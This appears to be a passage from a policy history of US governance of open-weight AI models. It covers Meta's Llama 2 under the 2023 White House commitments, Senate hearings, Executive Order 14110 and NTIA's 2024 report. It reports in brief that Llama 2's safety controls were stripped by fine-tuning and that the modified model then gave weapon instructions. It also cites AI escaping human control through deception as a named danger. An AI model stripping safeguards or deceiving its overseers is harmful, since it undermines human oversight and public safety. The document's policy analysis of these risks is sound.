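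### How Meta and outside analysts read the text

Kahn asked Meta how it reconciled the commitment on weights with its support for what he called open-source AI. A spokesperson repeated the company's general case for openness and said Meta had tested Llama 2 with its own experts and "select external partners".

Kahn took this to mean that Meta would publish future models and argue that it had considered the security risks. That was a reasonable guess, but it went further than the spokesperson's reported answer, which did not address whether Meta would publish a model that was in scope. Meta also had a simpler defence, because Llama 2 was out of scope and commitment 3 does not restrict deliberate publication.

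Meta was more precise in its October response for the summit, where it applied commitment 3 only to its unreleased weights for frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments". It repeated the promises to limit access, run an insider threat programme and keep the weights in a secure environment. It wrote that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but set no capability limit. Meta's reading was close to the text and let the company decide whether to publish.

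Ee and O'Brien, writing for GovAI, counted the lack of detail on open release among the announcement's most notable omissions. They found it unsurprising because Meta published some of its most advanced models, while most other signatories were reluctant to publish theirs.

Scharre was harsher, calling the sentence on releasing weights "only when intended" a "gaping hole in the voluntary commitments". He was right that it lets a company publish weights even though others can then remove the model's safeguards. His objection applies even more strongly to the commitments document, because the sentence he criticised at least requires the company to consider the risks, which commitment 3 does not.

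Fist argued that many of the other commitments would become much less valuable if companies could publish the weights of frontier models. This is convincing for safeguards such as refusals and watermarks, which users can remove, but less so for public reports and information sharing, which help people understand a model's dangers however the company releases it. Looking ahead to the executive order that the administration was preparing, Fist suggested that there should probably be limits on developers' ability to widely distribute models that could threaten national security.

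### The case for a narrow scope

The White House needed the companies' consent, which was easier to get for rules covering a few future models than for rules covering everything they made. Fist thought the seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. So many others could build specialised systems that he thought getting similar promises from all of them would be "near impossible".

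A narrow scope also avoids imposing the cost of extensive red-teaming on a start-up with a modest model. Some experts and smaller companies told the Associated Press that the regulation under discussion could favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because small competitors might be unable to afford compliance. The cost argument applies less to Meta, which could afford extensive red-teaming of Llama 2 before the commitments existed.

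A narrow scope also focuses testing on models with abilities nobody has seen before. Clegg had made a similar argument about regulation. *Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation*, a Washington Post newsletter by Oremus and Nix (2023), quoted him as saying that neither LLaMA nor its successor was "even remotely knocking on the door" of capabilities that might require a licence. Meta was also promoting Llama 2 as a major advance, and Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) observed that Clegg wanted people to be impressed by the model's power, but not so impressed that they worried about misuse.

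Llama 2 was far from the frontier, as Clegg said, but the fraud, malware and sexual images that concerned the senators in June did not require a frontier model. Kahn likewise objected that the commitments did nothing about the misuse of models already available. Their narrow scope therefore makes more sense for new and severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, than for harms that weaker models can already cause.

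### Who shaped the wording

The public evidence shows that both the administration and the companies contributed to the commitments, but not who wrote which words. In his statement on the announcement, Meta's Nick Clegg called the process "White House-led". Meta later wrote that the commitments were "built with input from leading AI companies" in close collaboration with the White House. The administration had also consulted 20 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, whose government backed the open-weight model Falcon.

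None of these accounts identifies who proposed the scope clause or who limited commitment 3 to unreleased weights. The limits suited Meta, but that is not evidence that Meta asked for them. They also suited closed developers, which had their own reasons to prefer few obligations and strong protection for trade secrets.

There also appears to be no public evidence on whether the officials who negotiated the commitments knew in advance when Meta would release Llama 2. Oremus and Nix reported the week before the release that Clegg had discussed AI policy with people in the White House. In the same interview he referred to "LLaMA version two", so the model's existence was not secret. But their newsletter does not show that he told officials the date or terms of the release. The release was public by the time the White House official briefed reporters on July 20, but FedScoop's account of the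 call does not mention Llama 2 or open-weight models.

Meta released Llama 2 three days before the announcement. It had little to gain from publishing before it signed, because the model would have been out of scope even if Meta had released it the week after. The timing does not show that Meta hurried, or that officials designed the scope clause to accommodate Llama 2.

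## Congressional hearings, the September 2023 commitments and later compliance

Four days after the White House announced the July commitments, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard three AI experts warn about the open release of powerful models. On September 12, eight more companies signed a version of the commitments with a different scope clause, based on how a new model compares with the same company's previous best. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg and one of Meta's critics argued about Llama 2 in front of senators. Researchers who later checked the companies' public disclosures found little evidence of how most companies protected their model weights.

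### The Senate hearing of July 25

The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer science professors, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Nobody from Meta testified. Blumenthal called the July commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He wanted the hearing to lead to enforceable laws, including licences for companies that develop high-risk AI.

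Open release first came up in a discussion of elections. Amodei supported watermarks on AI-generated images and sound. Bengio warned that the weights of several models were already public and that not everyone who used them would obey a labelling law. Training a large model might cost $100 million, he said, but people could cheaply fine-tune a published one to behave like an internet troll.

Bengio said he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited suggestions, Bengio proposed, as an immediate step, "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought governments could achieve this because very few companies, including the seven July signatories, could train them. His proposal went much further than the July commitments. But an American rule would not have bound foreign developers such as Falcon's.

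Blumenthal returned to the subject in his last question, when he said people had made a version of Stable Diffusion specifically to produce nonconsensual sexual images. He acknowledged that Meta had documented its safety work better for Llama 2 than for LLaMA, but suspected that business decisions were driving the company.

Bengio's second answer was more measured. He had supported open source throughout his career and thought only a tiny minority of open-source code could be dangerous. He worried that as models improved, malicious users would need less expertise and little computing power. He asked the government to define a dangerous system and to make sure developers evaluated models carefully before release, because the July signatories probably each had their own interpretation. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, since a rich criminal could use their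 code to train something dangerous.

Bengio quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. The comparison is a good argument for keeping some models closed, but it does not help decide which ones, because language models have many harmless uses and bombs have almost none.

Amodei did not consider small and medium-sized models seriously dangerous, and said the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited". Those models presumably included Llama 2, released a week earlier. He was concerned about where development was heading. Anthropic had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with outside experts, and found that AI tools could supply some steps in making a biological weapon that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a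 substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing steps within two to three years.

Amodei told the senators that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, and he wanted Congress to challenge advocates of openness to make safeguards that users could not easily remove. He also called "open source" a misnomer for models that large companies spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and suggested that those companies should have different obligations from small developers.

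Anthropic sold access to closed models, so it could benefit from limits on free competitors. Amodei's testimony is more credible because he admitted that existing open models posed limited risks, which did not serve that interest. His forecast was harder to check because he described the biology study only in outline.

Russell raised the question of liability by imagining a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label warning customers not to put too much of it in one place. He argued that nobody would think the label freed the company from responsibility if a customer built a bomb, and that developers who publish models should consider whether they too are liable for misuse. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2 is similar to Russell's label because it forbids dangerous uses without preventing them.

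Russell also wanted the government to force companies to recall AI systems that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. A recall could not retrieve downloaded weights, but the threat of one might make a company more careful about publishing them, especially if it could not sell anything else until it had fixed the problem. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that many consumers ignore recalls even of ordinary products.

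Nobody discussed whether restricting open models would strengthen the largest AI companies. Hawley said it would be dystopian for "one or two or three corporations" to control AI, and questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Limits on open release could contribute to the concentration he feared, as he and Blumenthal had acknowledged in their June letter.

### The argument over Llama 2 on September 13

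Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reported that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer considered ordinary committee hearings insufficient for AI. He and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young instead hosted nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) described the first as a closed-door gathering of technology chief executives. Public knowledge of it therefore comes from prepared statements and from people who spoke to reporters.

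In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) agreed that Congress should engage with AI "to support innovation and safeguards". Fortune (2023) quoted him saying that open source "democratizes access to these tools" and helps level the playing field. The magazine observed that the executives' recommendations largely followed their companies' interests.

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, challenged Zuckerberg. According to the Press Herald, Harris said that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The newspaper cited two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, and Meta declined to comment. The notes for the Center's podcast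 episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirm that Harris criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

Two senators who attended the meeting later told a reporter that the weapon was anthrax and that Zuckerberg had said people could learn to make it from YouTube. Harris answered that no such guides came up on YouTube, and that they would not be as detailed as Llama 2's instructions. The meeting then moved on to the next speaker.

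Harris's claim about the safety controls is easy to believe, because Stanford had fine-tuned a small LLaMA model for less than $100 and Meta had published base versions of Llama 2 that had no refusal training to remove. It is much harder to judge whether the weapon instructions were useful. A language model can write detailed instructions that do not work, and Harris does not appear to have published the instructions or an expert's assessment of them.

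Amodei's July testimony weakens Zuckerberg's marginal-risk argument. If people cannot find some of the necessary knowledge on Google or in textbooks, a web search is not a full substitute for a capable model. But the testimony also weakens Harris's case. AI tools could fill those gaps only unreliably, and Llama 2 was well behind the best of them, so it probably added little to what an attacker could already learn.

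Open models came up again at the seventh forum, on November 29, which Stability AI's head of public policy attended, according to Miller. After the last two forums, in December, Rounds said it was time for the Senate's committees to step in.

### The new scope clause

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* on September 12. The document covers the same eight subjects as the July commitments. July's scope clause set the threshold at the industry frontier, but the September text set it at "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

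The table shows how the change affects the commitments that mention particular models, assuming that "current" in the September clause refers to the time of each new model, not to September 2023.

| New model | July clause | September clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than every existing model | Covered | Covered |
| Its developer's best, but weaker than GPT-4 | Not covered | Covered |
| Its developer's best and stronger than GPT-4, but behind a newer competitor | Covered only if the frontier stays fixed at July 2023 | Covered |
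| Stronger than GPT-4, but weaker than its developer's best | Covered only if the frontier stays fixed at July 2023 | Not covered |

The September clause is broader for most companies, because few can surpass the best models in the industry but nearly all hope to improve on their own. The last row shows an exception. A leading developer could release a cheaper, slightly weaker version of its best model, and the September clause would not cover it even if it were far more capable than anything available in 2023.

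The word "produced" creates a similar problem. A company that trains a very strong model for internal use and then releases a weaker one could argue that the released model is out of scope, because the company has already produced something better. The clause also gives no threshold for a company that has not yet built a model of its own.

A drawback of the broader scope is that a small company may have to red-team a modest improvement even when much stronger models are already available and the new model therefore adds little risk. The September text partly accounts for this. Companies are to manage risks according to each system's capabilities, and they need to red-team for dangers such as biological weapons only where these are relevant to the model.

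### What it meant for Stability AI

Stability AI is the most useful September signatory to compare with Meta because it also published weights. The change from July's clause to September's made the most difference to its language models, the first of which were small and far from the frontier. Under July's clause, Stability could have released a better language model, still much weaker than GPT-4, without taking on any model-specific duties. Under September's clause, it would have to red-team the model for a major release, guard the weights until publication, encourage people to report flaws and publish a report on what the model can and cannot do.

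The difference is smaller for image generators. FTC staff thought open image generators had already overtaken the closed ones that inspired them, so a new version of Stable Diffusion might also have met the July threshold if it was better than every other available image generator. Under the September clause, it only had to be better than Stability's own image generators.

The September clause, unlike July's, has no separate comparison for image models. A company that makes both language and image models would have trouble deciding whether a new language model is "overall more powerful" than Stable Diffusion. Comparing each model with earlier ones of the same type would be sensible, but the text leaves this to the company.

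Stability also promised a watermark or record of origin for images from new systems in scope, and a tool to recognise those images. The promise applies only to systems introduced after the company develops its watermarking method, and the text sets no deadline for developing it.

The new clause did not affect models that were already public, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The commitments also did not apply to people who fine-tuned Stability's models, such as the group Blumenthal had described at the hearing, because those people had not signed them.

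### If Meta had signed the September version

Under the September wording, Meta's threshold would have been the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A successor that was better overall but weaker than GPT-4 would have been covered, whereas July's clause excluded it. Meta would have had to red-team that successor with independent experts, protect the files before launch and report the results. It had done much of this for Llama 2 without any commitment, so the main effect would have been to make the same work an explicit promise for the next model.

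Some of Meta's future models would still have been out of scope. Meta released Llama 2 in several sizes, and a new family might include a small model that outperformed the small Llama 2 but not the largest. That model would not be covered, although small models are the easiest to run on a home computer. A specialised model that beat Llama 2 only at writing code would probably be out of scope too, as under July's clause.

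The September text would not have stopped Meta from publishing weights, because commitment 3 did not change in substance. The new scope clause only increased the number of models whose weights a company had to guard before release.

### Which version applied to whom

The White House did not mention the new scope clause when it announced the second round, and the text does not include a reason for it. One plausible explanation is that July's clause would have covered few, if any, models from companies such as Adobe and Palantir, so their signatures would have meant little. No official appears to have confirmed this publicly.

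There is also no sign that the July signatories adopted the new clause. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified" the scope when the eight companies joined, which could suggest that it changed for all the signatories, but they do not show that the first seven companies signed again. Meta's October response for the UK summit cited the commitments without specifying a version.

Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. In its announcement, the White House described the commitments that 15 companies had made the previous year as a single set and did not say which text Apple had signed.

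Because the commitments were voluntary, the White House could not widen a company's promises without that company's agreement, so each of the first 15 companies was probably still held to the text it had signed. Stability AI, a start-up, therefore had a broader testing commitment than Meta, which had far more money and stronger language models. Stability AI had to test every new model that was better than its last one, while Meta had promised such testing only for a model beyond the industry frontier.

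### Scoring the companies

In 2025, Wang and colleagues published what they described as the first comprehensive analysis of whether the companies had kept these commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from their wording. A company received a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what the indicator described, and none otherwise. The researchers used only material the companies had released themselves, not press reports or leaks.

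Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

The average score was 53.3 per cent, or 54 in the paper's abstract. The table gives the results for some of the 16 companies.

| Company | Signed | Overall score, per cent | Weight security, per cent |
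|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 66.7 | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7 | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3 | 0 |

The July signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September signatories 44.6 per cent. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, their higher scores may partly reflect things they would have done without signing.

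Companies scored lower on weight security than on any other commitment. Its three indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, detection of insider threats and limits on staff access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of them, and 11 companies met none. The paper's abstract gives the average score as 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The lower figure fits the individual scores, because with 11 companies at zero and none at full marks, the average could not have exceeded 21 per cent.

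### How the study treated open-weight developers

Meta and Stability AI were among the companies that scored zero for weight security. Wang and colleagues mentioned no allowance for companies that publish their weights. They scored each company on its flagship model, and weights that are already public cannot be protected from theft.

The scoring was more lenient on watermarking than on weight security. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks because they had nothing to watermark, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92.2 per cent. Treating weight security the same way would have given open-weight developers full marks for having nothing to protect. That would have been too generous, because these developers keep their weights private during development, which is when commitment 3 applies. It would have been fairer to look for evidence of how they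 protected in-scope models before release.

The researchers also rejected Meta's claim that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. They counted this as public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only when a company shared more than it had made public. The distinction is reasonable, because governments and competitors can study a model whose weights are published but learn about its dangers at the same time as everyone else. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

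### What public disclosure can prove

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only commitment 6 required companies to publish reports. Describing security measures in detail could also help someone steal the model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this risk but thought the companies that had disclosed less could probably disclose more without endangering their models, since at least one company had published evidence for each of the three weight-security indicators.

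A point shows that a company published a description of its security practices, but not that the practices are good or that anyone checked them. Because the researchers excluded leaks and press reports, a company could have had its weights stolen with no effect on its score.

Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims about an open-weight model. If a company reports that its model refuses to write malware, anyone can download the model and test that claim. But they cannot tell from the files whether the company ran the same test before release or how many employees had access to the weights.

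Asking companies directly has similar limits, because their answers are also their own accounts of their work. MIT Technology Review asked a year after the July announcement and received answers from six of the seven original signatories. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future agreements include a way for the public to verify compliance. For example, six months after signing, companies could report what they had done for each commitment and whether they had changed anything because of it. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its commitments. The researchers praised the page as a model for other companies but did not treat it as proof that Anthropic had kept those commitments.

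## The executive order of October 2023 and the Commerce Department's report of July 2024

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In it he ordered a study of what the government should do about powerful models whose weights anyone can download, a question the July commitments had not raised. He also required some companies to report on their largest models, but did not forbid anyone to publish weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions.

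### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities:

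- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many kinds of target;
- escaping human control through deception.

The definition's wording on easy modification matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them. In July 2023, by contrast, the companies had not promised to test modified copies. The definition also covers models with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses, so Meta could not have taken a Llama chat model outside it by training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

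The size requirement is harder to defend. "Tens of billions" could mean at least 10 billion parameters or at least 20 billion, and NTIA later set the threshold at 10 billion. Either figure excludes many image generators, although people had used them to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA acknowledged that people can make deepfake videos on a personal computer.

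The order also did not say how to test whether a model was dangerous enough to meet its definition. NTIA wrote in its report that the largest Llama 2 model met the definition, but also that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. NTIA may have considered only Llama 2's size, or another danger such as cyberattacks.

### What companies had to report

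Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so. The companies had to describe:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated threats;
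- who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Unlike the July 2023 commitments, the order's reporting requirement was legally binding. But companies only had to describe their security, not meet a standard, and no red-teaming result would block a release. If Meta had trained a model large enough to be covered and found that it helped people make biological weapons, it would have had to tell the government, but the order would not have stopped it from publishing the weights. Officials would at least have had a warning while the model was still private.

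The executive order's requirement to report who possessed a model's weights made sense for a closed model. Once the weights were published, a developer could no longer know who had them, and the order did not explain what the developer should report in that case.

### How far Meta's models were from the threshold

The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models the reporting duty covered, and to update that decision regularly. Until then, it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A common rule gives a good estimate of a language model's total:

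training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the work a computer does for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, the result is:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

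That is roughly 120 times below the threshold. The table applies the same rule to other Meta models, including two from 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 180 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 120 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 140 |
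| Llama 3.1, 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 |

Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models gives the same total for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the rule works well here. Meta published that model's weights in July 2024, a week before NTIA released its report. It was by far the largest Llama model yet, but Meta trained it with less than half the compute needed to reach the threshold. A model the size of Llama 2 would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach it.

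The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Llama 2 was trained with about eight times that much computation, but on ordinary text, so this threshold did not apply to it either. The lower figure makes sense if a specialised model can be dangerous without being large.

A threshold based on computing power is easier to apply than the July scope clause, which depended on an undefined comparison with rival models. A company can calculate the FLOP before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure if the company publishes the model's size and number of training tokens. But the figure measures the computation used in training rather than the model's capabilities. It also barely reflects fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

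NTIA illustrated the problem with numerical limits by noting that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the largest Llama 2 on several tests. The Llama 3 model was too small to meet the order's definition, but NTIA counted the weaker Llama 2 model as meeting it. The table suggests that computing power is a better measure than size, since Meta used nearly as much of it on the small model as on the large one. NTIA considered such figures useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but wanted officials to also consider other factors, including the training data, what a model can do in tests and how many people use it.

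### The section on widely available weights

Section 4.6 of the order directly addresses the publication of model weights. It says that when a dual-use foundation model's weights are widely available, "there can be substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". The risk it names is that users may remove the safeguards.

Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back. The department had to ask about the dangers of fine-tuning, the benefits for research, including safety research, and voluntary, regulatory or international ways to manage both. This was a weaker measure than the limits on distribution that Tim Fist of CNAS had suggested in July.

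Another part of the order could also have led to limits on publication. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to study whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways to oversee the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might pose this risk. Both studies left the decision about any restrictions for later.

### The campaign for openness

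Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in the same week as the order and the UK's AI Safety Summit. The statement described openness as "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety. It eventually attracted more than 1,800 signatures, including those of Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and the French and Taiwanese digital ministers.

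The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that rushed regulation could concentrate power. They also admitted that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so a signatory could still want Meta to keep a particularly dangerous model closed.

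Supporters of restrictions later told NTIA that they could keep dangerous tools away from malicious users. They thought, for example, that restricting models trained on biological data might make it harder to design a weapon, and that other restrictions might stop rival countries from building on American work. Public scrutiny does not address either concern, since a hostile government can use a model without reporting its flaws.

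The investors were more hostile to the order itself. According to the Press Herald, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter signed by Mensch, the chief executives of Shopify and the software company Replit, and others. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said reporting to the government would probably make AI development harder and more expensive. He and Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory, also thought the order could affect open-source developers. Ng warned that large companies might use lobbyists to shape regulation at the expense of small ones.

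Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, went further a few months later. In an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), he called parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that established companies had shaped the rules in their own favour.

The cost argument is weak against the order as Biden signed it. A start-up that fine-tuned Llama 2 was far below the order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Only companies able to spend enormous sums on training could reach it, and critics accused these same companies of wanting the rules. The investors' argument about the future was stronger, because the Commerce Department could lower the threshold and the consultation might lead to limits on publication. Andreessen Horowitz also had money at stake, since it invests in start-ups that benefit from free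 models.

The letter made a serious error in claiming that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its answers. Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later acknowledged that the claim was untrue.

The largest AI companies argued the opposite, saying that the technology carried serious risks and that good regulation could prevent harm, encourage investment and reassure the public. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued at the summit that governments should help test new models because developers should not "mark their own homework". That is a good reason to require reports from the biggest developers, but it does not show that the government should stop smaller ones from publishing weights. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman said that governments should be careful not to damage competition.

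### What NTIA asked

NTIA opened its consultation in February 2024 with a notice titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and gave the public until March 27 to respond. At the launch, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told reporters that open-weight models had "a lot of potential for innovation" but raised important questions, Federal News Network reported.

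NTIA asked nine main questions, most with several parts. It first asked what "widely available" should mean, and whether a model should count once 10,000 organisations have it, once a million do, or only once its developer publishes it openly. The 10,000 threshold could have covered a gated release such as the first LLaMA's, for which Meta received more than 100,000 access requests.

NTIA also asked how the risks and benefits of open-weight models compare with those of closed models, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public. It asked whether sites such as Hugging Face should refuse to host models that fail safety standards, and whether some people should not have access at all. It also asked whether the order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would still be useful in the long term, especially for open-weight models.

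NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments but did not say how many favoured restrictions, so the total does not show where opinion lay. It cited responses from organisations including Google, Intel, Hugging Face, trade associations and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Many of the respondents it cited agreed that openness is a matter of degree.

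Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, stressed that publication is irreversible and that monitoring is difficult afterwards. GitHub replied that most material on the internet remains obscure until platforms help it spread, so governments could also look at the platforms. In a joint letter, Mozilla and CDT urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

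### Three conditions for marginal risk

NTIA based its report on marginal risk, the harm that open-weight models add to what is already possible. It applied the same test to benefits and said that commenters generally supported this approach. A risk or benefit had to meet three conditions to count:

1. It is greater when the model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models and for technology other than AI, such as search engines.
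3. It comes from future models and goes beyond what models that are already public can do.

Under the test, the government cannot blame open-weight models for harms that would happen anyway. But the second condition excludes much of the harm that had alarmed the senators in 2023. NTIA acknowledged that offenders who make sexual images of children mostly use models with far fewer than 10 billion parameters, which a restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have covered.

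The third condition follows from the fact that nobody can recall published weights, and NTIA applied it mainly to proposals to restrict publication. It could also let danger build up gradually. If each of five models makes a weapon slightly easier to build than the one before, none of them adds much risk, but the fifth could be far more dangerous than anything available at the start. Officials would also have to compare new models with a fixed baseline to catch this.

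### What NTIA found

NTIA found that neither open-weight nor closed models offered more help with building weapons than information already on the internet. Building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model cannot supply. This conclusion was firmer than Dario Amodei's Senate testimony a year earlier that AI tools could supply some missing steps, though unreliably. NTIA warned that future models might be different, especially if they reasoned better or learned from confidential data.

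The evidence on cyberattacks was mixed. NTIA thought phishing and similar tricks might be the most significant danger in the near term, and wrote that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login details. But hackers already had plenty of free tools, and some might not bother to learn a new one. Defenders could use open-weight models too.

NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict publication, for example through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. It could leave developers alone or support them with subsidies and government contracts. Or it could monitor the risks and prepare to respond.

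Restrictions on publishing weights might keep dangerous models away from some people, but NTIA thought they would also slow safety research and could drive investment abroad. Other countries might keep publishing weights, and some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publication as free speech. A hands-off policy would burden developers the least but leave the government poorly informed about new dangers.

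NTIA chose monitoring, having found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. In its press release, *NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation*, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness". That is fair for the models of 2024, but it plays down NTIA's decision to keep the option of restricting later models.

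The choice to monitor rather than restrict was reasonable on the evidence, since restrictions would have had immediate drawbacks, while nobody had measured the harms they were meant to prevent. It was also risky, because monitoring would work only if officials could see a danger before a developer released the model.

### How monitoring was meant to work

To address the timing problem, NTIA proposed monitoring closed models. It thought an ability that appeared in the best closed model would probably reach open-weight models within months or years. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. If a closed model became good at designing pathogens, officials would have that long to decide whether to restrict open-weight models with the same ability. The method fails if an open-weight model develops an ability first.

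Monitoring was to have three stages:

1. **Collect evidence.** Agencies would do their own research, fund outside work and encourage audits of both closed and open-weight models, making them compulsory where the law allowed. They would also decide which models needed testing before anyone published the weights. For each risk, they would choose warning signs and set a threshold for each sign.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the warning signs with the thresholds and track how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones.
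3. **Act on it.** If a model crossed a threshold and its added risks substantially outweighed its added benefits, the government could restrict access. It could also act elsewhere, for example by controlling laboratory materials or improving filters for phishing emails.

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, was already planning to test leading models before and after release. But NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It recommended hiring technical, legal and social science experts.

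An appendix shows how officials might respond to a model that helps someone build a weapon. They would consider how much training the person still needs and how hard the materials are to get, and the table lists the options for each combination. "Models" means restricting certain classes of open-weight and closed models, "materials" means restricting physical supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models with sensitive data.

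| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or specialist bachelor's degree | Specialist master's degree | Specialist doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
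| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

Under this scheme, the government could always consider restricting the weights of a model that helped an average adult, but never those of a model that helped only people with doctorates. The scheme is more precise than anything in the July commitments because it connects a test result to a possible government response. NTIA stressed that the scheme was only an illustration and that experts would have to set the real thresholds.

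### After the order was gone

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the order's instruction to collect reports on the largest models, which could have given officials information about those models before release.

NTIA's monitoring plan was only advice, so there was no rule for Trump to repeal. NTIA had not made any one agency responsible for the whole plan or set a start date. No administration appears to have publicly adopted thresholds for open-weight models based on the plan. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 revived some of the 2023 order's other work. The Congressional Research Service describes the new order as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models without requiring licences.

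## Federal policy on open-weight models, 2025 and 2026

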